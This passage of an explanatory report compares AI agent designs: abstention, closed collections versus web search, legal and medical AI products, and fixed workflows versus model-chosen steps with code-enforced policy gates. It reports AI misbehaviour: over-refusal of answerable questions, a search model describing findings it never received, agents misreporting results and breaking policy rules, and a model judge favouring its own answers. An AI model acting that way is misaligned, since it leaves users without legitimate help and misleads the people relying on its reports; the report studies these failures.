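Other agents ignored the tool's refusals. Search-R1, a model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time. It kept searching, and in 72% of the wrong answers that followed, its reasoning described a finding it had never received. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, which can be useful for general knowledge but is dangerous for a shop's own rules, because a model can only guess them.

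Joren and colleagues used a separate program to decide when to answer. It combined a judgement of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's own estimate that it was right, and withheld answers that scored below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers, among those the system gave, by 2–10%. An operator can lower the threshold to answer more questions or raise it to make fewer errors. For questions about its own policy, a shop may prefer never to answer without sufficient passages, since it should not promise customers a return period that the model guessed, even if the guess happens to be right.

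Training can also teach a model to abstain, but the model usually then declines some answerable questions too. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing or wrong. On their main test it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and gave a correct explanation for 55.1%, but it also declined 20.4% of the answerable ones. An explanation would help at the refund desk, where the agent could ask whether the opened headphones are faulty instead of just declining to answer.

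General models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions even though it had enough information, compared with 12.0% for a large Qwen3 model. Every unnecessary refusal leaves work for a person, so a business should measure false refusals as well as false answers.

A simple test is to ask questions that the collection cannot answer. In their version of this test, Do Rosario and colleagues call these questions canaries and count any attempt to answer one as a failure, even if the answer is true. Google's Gemini service attempted 53 of the 54 canaries, OpenAI's attempted 12 and CustomGPT.ai's attempted 9. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were correct, so this scoring is harsh for a general assistant, but it is appropriate for a refund agent that must use only the shop's policy. The shop could write 50 such questions in an afternoon.

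### A closed collection or the open web

To compare a closed collection with the web, a tester would run one model on the same questions with the collection, with web search, and with neither. Most available studies compare only two of these three conditions or change several things at once.

Web search can help a model that would otherwise rely on memory. *Look It Up* (2025) found that search substantially improved the factual accuracy of closed models at low cost. One precise search worked well for stable facts, but repeated searches brought diminishing returns on fast-changing facts, often because the model had written a poor query.

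Agents that search the open web also make unsupported claims. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six such agents that write reports. Between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims were fabricated or cited a document that did not support them. These rates are not fairly comparable with the 1–18% of claims in the legal study, because Zhan and colleagues chose 100 tasks on which agents were especially likely to hallucinate and made 25 of them impossible to answer.

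A small collection leaves less room for search errors. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave three models every article they needed plus 20 irrelevant ones, and compared this with a search of all 609 articles in a collection. All three models answered more accurately with the supplied articles than with search, even when the search could return up to 100 results. The test had only 50 questions, and a real system has no advance list of the articles each question needs. But a shop whose returns rules fill ten pages can give the model all ten with every question and avoid the search.

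Restricting the sources is not always enough for professional work. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, point out that a search engine restricted to patents is good enough for a scientist who wants a quick overview. A patent examiner may search for days, because one missed document can have legal consequences. She needs tools such as precise queries and a record of what she has searched. A language model that summarises the five best matches would be a poor substitute, even with a carefully chosen collection.

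### When to close the collection

A closed collection helps most with exact facts that the model could not have learned in training and that somebody keeps up to date, such as the shop's return period, its price list and its record of an order. The shop also controls what goes into the collection, which keeps out pages written by strangers, including any that contain hidden instructions.

A fixed knowledge base can do harm when its documents are out of date, because the agent repeats an old rule with a citation that makes it look trustworthy. It can also lower accuracy on subjects the model already knows well, as it did for small models on medical questions. When a question goes beyond the collection, the agent may refuse even though the answer is easy to find elsewhere, or it may rely on a similar passage that doesn't answer the question.

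The refund desk will get both kinds of question. If the customer who was in hospital asks how long the shop accepts returns, the agent should use only the shop's policy and abstain if it finds nothing there. If she asks whether her country's law gives her longer, the policy may not cover this, and an official website could have the answer. The trusted-sources-first design of Haque and colleagues would suit that question, provided the agent makes clear which part of its answer is the shop's promise and which part it found elsewhere.

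## Do specialist products beat general chat systems in law and medicine?

Lawyers can buy AI assistants that search statutes and court decisions, and doctors can buy ones that search guidelines and medical journals. These products restrict a model's task and sources, but they usually leave any action to the professional who reads the answer. Their sellers say they are more dependable than general chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In the main legal comparison, the two kinds had nearly the same accuracy, but the specialist products did better on citations. In medicine, the main studies contradict each other.

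### Legal research

Legal publishers promoted their AI research tools partly by promising that answers drawn from a real legal database would not contain invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this in 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?*. Leading tools from companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated over 17% of the time, according to the summary of that study in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026). GPT-4, the general model in the comparison, hallucinated more often. The result disproved the boldest marketing claims, but it is weak evidence about today's products because models have improved and general assistants now search the web.

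Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested ChatGPT alongside three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. For its *VLAIR* (2025), law firms wrote 200 questions on US law, with reference answers. The four systems answered them in July 2025, and lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing where each came from.

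The graders scored answers on accuracy (50% of the total), authoritativeness (40%) and appropriateness (10%). Authoritativeness measured whether an answer cited relevant sources that exist and are still good law. Appropriateness measured whether a lawyer could share the answer with a colleague or client without editing it.

All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. These figures are shares of the available points. An answer that reached the right conclusion despite minor errors earned two points out of three, so a score of 80% does not mean that four in five answers were fully correct.

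The legal products' advantage was in their sources. They scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, which adds 2.4 points to the overall score. That lead matters much more to a lawyer who has to cite the law in court than to someone who only wants to understand a rule. The overall differences between products may be partly chance. Vals AI used 199 questions after discarding a faulty one. If scores on those questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of each product's average would be about two points.

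Relying on a closed collection helped the legal products on some questions and hurt them on others. When asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, they answered correctly, while ChatGPT told the user to check official websites. When asked how many states require a standard application form for financial help with hospital bills, ChatGPT correctly identified two states with such laws in force, though it cited only an article about the laws. The legal products missed some or all of the relevant laws. ChatGPT also had better sources on questions that needed the latest information, because it searched the open web by default.

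Much American law is public, so a general assistant with web search can find many of the same documents as a legal product. This probably helps explain the tie on accuracy. It also makes the tie weak evidence about a shop's refund agent, which works from private records.

The systems failed in different ways, which the averages do not show. Counsel Stack had the highest score on every criterion but returned no answer to four questions because of technical faults, and Midpage failed in the same way on three. On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it could not find the right documents, but it often answered from memory anyway and earned some credit. The lawyers had the lowest average but fewer scores of zero than the AI products, partly because their short answers were often correct but incomplete.

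The best-known legal research companies did not take part in the Vals AI study. Vals AI invited the most widely used vendors, and some had signed up for legal research in its earlier study, but they opted out once it became a separate test. Participants could also withdraw before publication. The study makes legal products look better than they typically are if vendors who expected bad results stayed away, but worse if the companies with the largest databases would have done well. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

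The test was simpler than legal work because each question specified which jurisdiction to search and nobody asked follow-up questions. Even so, scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not. Vals AI suggests that a workflow designed to search all 50 states would do much better on a survey of state laws, but it did not test one.

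In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial from 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources, with OpenAI's general model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. o1-preview added more analytical depth but also introduced some hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. This fits the Vals AI results, in which the specialist products were better on sources but not on reasoning. But the participants were students, and much stronger general models have since replaced o1-preview.

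### General models ahead in medicine

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are widely used clinical products that answer doctors' questions from medical literature. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published Vishwanath's *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a study from NYU Langone Health in New York that compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search switched on.

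The researchers used three sets of questions. The first was a sample of 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 items from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published with criteria for grading the replies. The third was a new set of 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had sent to the hospital's private version of GPT during their work.

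The general models beat both clinical products on all three sets. The new set is the most informative because 12 US clinicians graded it without knowing which system wrote each answer. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers included Google's AI Overview, the free summary above search results, for comparison. The last column of the table counts optional notes in which graders said a low-scoring answer left out something important for safety.

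| System | Average score | Queries refused | Notes of a safety omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 3 |

The graders often disagreed about individual answers, though usually by only one point. Their agreement was just 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between similarly ranked systems mean little. The gap between the general models and the clinical products is better supported, because all 12 clinicians ranked the general models higher.

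UpToDate's low score may be largely due to its refusals. If graders gave each refusal the minimum score of 1, the answers it did give would average about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. A hospital would then have to choose between a product that answers well but refuses a fifth of queries and one that answers nearly all of them.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity. It averaged about 3.37 on the other three dimensions, if the overall score is a simple average of all four. Poor clarity therefore explains part of its deficit but probably not all of it. Graders also noted incomplete answers more often for OpenEvidence than for any of the three general models, although these notes were optional and the researchers categorized them afterwards.

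The graders also marked answers that they considered harmful or hallucinated, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. This is only weak evidence that they are equally safe, because serious errors are rare. With 100 queries, a difference between error rates of, for example, 4% and 9% would usually not be statistically significant.

### What the critics objected to

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and asked the journal to retract it. Some of its objections resembled those the journal's reviewers had raised about an earlier version. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), as that version was titled, used older models and only the two public sets of questions, with no clinicians as graders.

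Contamination is the most serious problem with the public sets. MedQA and HealthBench are available online, so a general model may have seen the answers in training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told STAT News that his company had chosen not to train on these sets (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). Vishwanath and his colleagues created the set of clinicians' queries in response to the reviewers. The general models still did better on those queries, which had never been public, so contamination cannot explain the whole result.

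OpenEvidence later publicised its own MedQA result. TechTarget reports that the product answered all 660 questions correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1%. The gap is about six questions, so MedQA is now too easy to rank these systems, even if none of them had seen the answers.

Another weakness of HealthBench is that OpenAI created it and an OpenAI model initially did all the grading, while another OpenAI model was among the systems tested. After the reviewers objected, the researchers switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the three general models under test, so each still helped grade its own answers. The researchers accepted that readers should treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

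The systems also received their questions in different ways. The researchers queried the general models through an API (a software interface), which let them fix the settings. The clinical products had no public API, so the researchers typed each question into a web browser, where hidden instructions or length limits could have affected the answer. They argued that this was unavoidable and that it reflects real use, because hospitals can reach general models through an API but can't reach these products that way.

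The dates of the tests also favoured the general models. The researchers queried these in February 2026, but some of the clinical products' answers to the public questions dated from September to November 2025. This problem does not affect the clinicians' set, the best part of the study, because the researchers queried the clinical products again in February for it.

A different objection is that clinicians may reward fluent writing. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, says holistic ratings favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. She still found the comparison on real queries one of the most compelling parts of the study. Blinded graders can still see a product's style, and a confident, well-organised answer may seem more correct to them. Testers could reduce this problem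 by having graders check individual claims against sources before they see the full answer.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company claimed that the researchers had asked for its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and hospital required. The allegation does not give a reason to distrust the blind ratings, but a researcher with a stake in the result could influence which questions go into a test, and the team published only sample questions from the new set. Releasing all 100, if patient privacy allowed, would let others check the selection for bias.

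### A competing study with OpenEvidence's help

Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. The resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), has not yet been peer reviewed. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026 and 187 from HealthBench.

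Each grader saw two answers to a question from their own specialty, shown side by side without the products' names. On each of five measures, the grader chose the better answer or called a tie. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The main analysis used ratings from graders who saw the answers without their citations.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
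|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence was the clear winner, but it did not win most of its comparisons outright. Across graders with and without citations, it beat Claude on accuracy 38% of the time, and in the rest the grader called a tie or preferred Claude. Source quality is also an odd measure for the graders who saw no citations, because they could judge sources only from what the text mentioned. OpenEvidence's lead on that measure grew to 59.3 points among graders who did see citations, but the citations might also have revealed which product wrote the answer.

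The preprint has some advantages over the *Nature Medicine* study. It drew on 149 doctors in 36 states instead of 12, matched them to questions by specialty, and made the questions, answers and ratings public. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its win. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter than the competitor's in 83% of comparisons, which may explain some of its poor result.

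However, OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the doctors who completed them. None of the researchers works for the company, and they planned the statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Even so, the choice of questions could bias the results, because doctors may send OpenEvidence the kinds of question that it answers well, and the company has presumably tuned its product to them.

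The doctors who took part may not be typical either. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Just over half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. The product's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among them and 22.6 points among the others, so familiarity with its style may have inflated the result.

### Why the two studies disagree

In each study, the kind of system that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. The NYU queries came from a hospital's version of GPT, and Feng and colleagues used queries sent to OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer, but the 20 examples that Feng and colleagues print are each one sentence or less.

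The choice of questions cannot be the whole explanation, because both groups also tested on samples from HealthBench, though different ones, and still got opposite results. General models led in the NYU study, while OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy in the preprint.

The two studies also graded answers differently. On HealthBench, the NYU team had models score each answer separately against written criteria, while Feng and colleagues had doctors compare two answers directly. This difference in method might explain why the first study favoured general systems and the second favoured OpenEvidence, but the use of models as judges probably does not explain it by itself. When Feng and colleagues had three general models judge the same comparisons, the models mostly picked the same best system as the doctors but often ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5's judgements strongly favoured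 its own answers.

The products had also changed. Feng and colleagues tested a version of OpenEvidence from June 2026, months after the NYU team collected its answers, and two of the three general models were also newer. They used OpenEvidence through an API, partly because text copied from its website can lose formatting or be cut short. If that happened in the NYU study, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's score for clarity, its weakest point. Nobody has tested this explanation. A better comparison would use both sets of doctors' questions, with the same versions of every system and the same graders.

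Neither study isolates the effect of restricting sources, because OpenEvidence also differs from a general assistant in its instructions, layout and possibly its underlying model. Feng and colleagues credit its lead to "targeted engineering and customization", which describes the whole product and not just its restricted sources.

Some doctors choose between the two kinds of system according to the question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. That is one expert's habit, but it suggests an explanation for conflicting results. A product restricted to good sources may be better at finding an established fact and worse at reasoning about an unusual patient, a difference that an overall average would hide.

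### Severe errors

ARISE, a research network that studies clinical AI, created a test called NOHARM from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. The test rates the harm that each plausible recommendation could cause. Palmer reports that four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. In most of these errors, the system left out something critical.

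The ARISE result is the best evidence for the clinical products, because ARISE is not one of the companies being compared and the result concerns severe errors, which matter more than awkward wording. The gap is also large, since even the worst clinical product did better than the best general model. NYU found no significant difference in harm, but its sample was much smaller, so the two findings do not conflict.

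The final NOHARM results included only clinical products whose companies agreed to give ARISE an API. UpToDate Expert AI was not among them. As in the Vals AI study, companies that expected to do badly could stay out, while ARISE could test general models without permission. The companies had also seen their own results on 100 of the questions from an earlier round of manual testing, and ARISE had published sample cases and its grading criteria. They could have used this information to improve their products before the final test, though there is no evidence that they did. One of Vishwanath's reviewers said that a clinical system beat the best general model by only a very narrow margin in an earlier version of NOHARM.

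### From a good answer to a good outcome

These comparisons leave out much of what a lawyer or doctor needs from such a product, including the ability to trace each claim to a source that supports it. The NYU team did not assess citations. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not check whether the cited papers support the answers.

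The published scores also don't show how often a lawyer or doctor would get a different answer by repeating a question. Vals AI submitted each question to each product at least three times to reduce random variation, but it reported averages rather than how often the answers changed. The medical researchers fixed the general models' settings to make their answers as repeatable as possible. The tests also used single questions, although a professional who gets a vague answer would normally ask again.

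An answer affects a client or patient only when somebody acts on it. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which people used AI to prepare court documents that contained invented citations or faulty legal analysis. They could have looked up the citations, and a product that made checking easier might have prevented some of the errors even if its answers were no more accurate. People also fail to act on good answers. In a randomised trial that formed part of the ARISE study, doctors who used AI performed better on safety, but they would have gained more if they had not frequently ignored good advice.

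Evidence on patients' health is the scarcest. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough to claim that any of these systems improves it. Rodman thinks this may be the wrong standard for a reference work, since nobody expects proof that a medical textbook lowers death rates. His argument is fair if doctors consult the product occasionally, but weaker if they rely on it to choose treatments.

A randomised trial that follows patients for years would give the clearest answer, but the product would change before the trial ended. Nadler and Oermann are on opposite sides of the dispute, but both favour large studies of real care. Oermann suggested to Palmer that researchers could follow the patients of doctors with and without access to these models. Nadler proposed comparing readmissions, medical errors, deaths and similar measures at hospitals that had adopted different tools by chance. Hospitals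 that buy different products also differ in their patients and staff, so researchers would have to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the AI.

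## Do fixed steps make agents more reliable than steps the model chooses?

The legal and medical products differ from general assistants in many ways, so their results cannot show the effect of any single restriction. Fixed steps are easier to study because a researcher can run the same model with the same tools twice, once following a developer's sequence and once choosing the order itself. In the best comparisons of this kind, fixed steps worked better for short problems with a known method, but not for long conversations with customers. With either design, agents follow rules better when code checks each action.

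### Five workflow patterns and one loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described five patterns in which code controls the overall course of the work. Later guides, such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adapted these patterns.

In a chain, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and a check between calls can stop an error from spreading. At the refund desk, one call might extract the order number from the customer's message, ordinary code would confirm that the order exists, and another call might then draft the reply.

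In routing, a model classifies the request and code then sends it down a prepared path. A message about broken headphones goes to repairs, and one about unwanted headphones goes to returns. Each path can have short, specific instructions, but a misclassified message gets the wrong treatment from then on.

Running several attempts in parallel and taking a majority vote suits a single difficult judgement, such as whether a photograph shows damage. If three independent attempts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three misread the photograph in the same way.

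A planner with workers suits jobs that vary in size. If a customer disputes charges on six orders, the planner can give each order to a separate worker and combine their findings. The developer fixes the cycle of planning, working and combining, while the planner decides how many parts to divide the job into.

In a writer-reviewer design, one model call drafts a reply and another checks it against the returns policy. The reviewer sends the draft back with comments until it passes or reaches a limit, such as three rounds. This helps only if the reviewer can detect faults that the writer missed.

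A model-directed agent instead picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, in a loop that researchers often call ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. At the refund desk, the agent can look at a customer's earlier orders if something in the latest one seems odd, but it can also skip checking the delivery date.

### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At *p* = 0.98, ten steps succeed about 82% of the time and fifty steps about 36%. To finish fifty steps 95% of the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

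One reason to prefer fixed steps is that they leave an agent fewer chances to fail. An agent that chooses its own steps has to choose each one correctly as well as carry it out. If it does each of these correctly 98% of the time, a ten-step task gives it twenty chances to fail, and it succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 82% when the steps are fixed.

The formula does not describe real agents exactly because their errors are correlated. A model that misunderstands the returns policy at the start may get every later step wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the agent finishes 98% of its tasks.

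*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Banking agents given files of written procedures filled in the details of account changes more accurately in all ten test conditions, but they did not complete more tasks. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tasks, which needed a median of eight correct changes. However, if each change succeeds or fails independently, a gain on each change should grow over a long task. Going from 84% to 86% per change would raise success over eight changes from 25% to 30%. Unless the gain in completed tasks was too small to detect, the extra correct changes probably fell in tasks that failed for some other reason.

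Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty steps and never rejects a good one, and the agent can retry each rejected step once. Each step then succeeds about 99.8% of the time, and the success rate over fifty steps rises from 36% to 89%. A good check can therefore improve reliability more than a moderately better model.

Whether an agent corrects an error depends partly on whether the error is visible to it. In Ritchie and colleagues' simulated computer-parts shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a customer's email address and searched for it. When the search found nobody, it searched another way. Kimi K2 Turbo had to find orders from August 2025 but searched August 2024 without noticing the mistake, then gave the year as 2025 in its answer. A developer could prevent Kimi's error with one line of code that checks the dates, whether the steps are fixed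 or chosen by the model.

### Consistency over repeated runs

The pass^*k* measure from τ-bench applies similar arithmetic to whole tasks, measuring how often *k* separate runs of a task all succeed. Testers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimated pass^2 is 60%.

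Faulty benchmark tasks do not explain the inconsistency that Yao and colleagues found in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later review that found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly, but consistency did not reliably improve.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied much more in the order in which they took them. A fixed workflow would remove that variation, but it would prevent failures only where the order matters. An agent can often look up a customer's purchase before or after the customer's profile and reach the same result.

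A successor, τ²-bench, added telecom support, where customers have to carry out some of the steps on their own devices. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer, completed 84.9% of τ²-bench tasks on single runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a larger open model, Gemma 4 26B, completed only 39.2% of the airline tasks and 52.4% of the retail tasks. Results from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing designs, even when the benchmark has the same name.

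The newest addition, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It simulates a bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. A task needs about 19 documents and between one and 33 tool calls. The agent has to find the bank's rules before it can follow them, and 51 of the tools appear only in the documents. In one example, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and her recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

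GPT-5.2 had the best single-run result, 25.5%, and no agent's pass^4 exceeded 13.4%. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents each task needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, for Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) still put published frontier results at around 25%, but stronger models have appeared since the original test.

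### Written rules and enforced rules

Agents do not reliably follow instructions, even simple ones. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) added one rule to the end of a project's instruction file and varied its wording. Claude Opus 5 complied 64–78% of the time, depending on the wording, and Claude Sonnet 5 complied 17–72% of the time. Two open models never got above about 20%. Rewording a rule can improve compliance a lot, but even with the best wording, Claude Opus 5 broke the rule more than a fifth of the time.

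Yu and colleagues tested whether code does better. Their system turns a company's written policy into rules, and a gate checks every proposed tool call against them. The gate relies only on what tools returned and what the customer wrote, so the model cannot pass the check by claiming that the customer agreed. The share of the airline agent's booking changes that broke a rule was 66.3% without the gate and 2.6% with it. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

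The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy, because most of the gate's refusals were for missing customer confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline violation rate without the gate was 36.8%, and the reduction is still large.

The effect on completed tasks was much less uniform, as the table of pass^*k* results shows.

| Runs that must all succeed | Airline, instructions only | Airline, with gate | Retail, instructions only | Retail, with gate |
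|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 40.6% | 39.0% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | – | – |

The airline gains for two, three and four runs were statistically significant, while none of the retail differences were. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gate makes agents more consistent. But many of the airline gains may come from agents making fewer changes to bookings. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse, so an agent that never changed a booking might pass up to 48% of them. With the gate, Gemma made a third as many changes and passed 47.6%. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, made only 28 changes in 250 runs and passed 46.8%, up from 22.8%. Refusing correctly is valuable, but these scores are weak evidence that the gate helped agents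 complete legitimate requests.

The retail results are more informative because the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it. Its raw success rate hardly changed, but 52 of the 239 retail runs that passed without the gate broke a rule, compared with 11 of the 229 that passed with it. The share of retail runs that passed without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% without the gate to 47.8% with it, though this gain nearly disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

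Sankar and colleagues found a similar pattern with five Qwen models. Their system checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and they proved that the checker applies the rules as written. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when the checker was off, and none when it was on. Average task success was 72.7% without the checker, 68.9% when it only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule the call had broken and how to comply. The success rate with explanations was not significantly different from the rate without the checker, so a shop should have its software explain each refusal to the agent.

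A checker that is proven to work can still enforce the wrong rules. When Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the airline policy, 37% of the candidate rules could not work as written, and software had to repair or reject them. In retail, the requirement to identify a customer before doing anything became a rule that blocked the tools that identify customers. When the extracted rules were not checked, more than half of the rules the system put into force could not work.

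Enforced rules can also block legitimate work that resembles a violation. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It stopped attackers, but it also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. Across the four groups of tasks that tested this, the gate lowered success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points. When Sankar and colleagues tried a read-only setting, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

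Some rules are hard to check in code. *PROBE* (2026) uses 20 policies for a flight-booking agent, of which code can check 16. The other four require judgements about language, including whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change. Sankar and colleagues avoid that judgement by having the customer confirm on a separate trusted screen. A refund desk could do the same with a confirmation button that shows the amount and the destination account, so software would not have to interpret an ambiguous reply.

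### The same task with fixed and free steps

The best-known early comparison came from software repair. In 2024, a system called Agentless fixed bugs in three set stages: locating the fault, writing a repair and validating it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this fixed pipeline as outperforming agents that planned their own work. At the time, this was good evidence that choosing their own steps hurt those agents more than it helped them.

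As models improved, coding tools have since moved towards letting the model choose its own steps, as Claude Code does. That shift alone does not prove that this design now works better than fixed steps, because the models, tools and tests all changed together.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared the same models answering in a chat and working in a loop where they could run their work and check the result. Among Qwen models with more than 2 billion parameters, the loop raised the pass rate by 24 to 65 percentage points. Models in the chat could not test their work, so the gain may come more from feedback than from the freedom to choose steps. Agentless, which uses a fixed pipeline, also validated its repairs, which suggests that fixed steps can provide part of the same benefit.

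Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the broadest direct comparison in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They spent about six weeks building fixed workflows for 19 tasks, then ran those workflows and a ReAct loop with the same tools on DeepSeek-V3.1. They also tested a single model call without tools. The table shows the share of correct answers on some of the tasks.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Model-directed loop | Single call |
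|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial data | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Tax calculation | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Work with medical records | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Calendar planning | 62% | 46% | 54% |
| Reasoning about dates | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52% | 56% | 11% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 47% |
| Average cost per 100 examples | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

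Fixed workflows did better on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less than half as much on average. But the financial questions and the tax calculation account for about half of the gap in accuracy. On the financial questions, the loop did far worse than a single call with no tools, so it was probably malfunctioning. Kumar and colleagues report that its tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly. A newer model might make fewer of these errors.

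A more serious problem with the comparison is that the researchers refined each workflow by hand but gave the loop a default prompt. When they also refined the prompts for the single call, its average rose from 47% to 56%, level with the loop. Much of that gain came from instructions that suggested a procedure. Refining the loop's prompt might therefore have closed its eight-point gap with the workflows, and the result partly measures how much it helps to have someone think through how to do the task.

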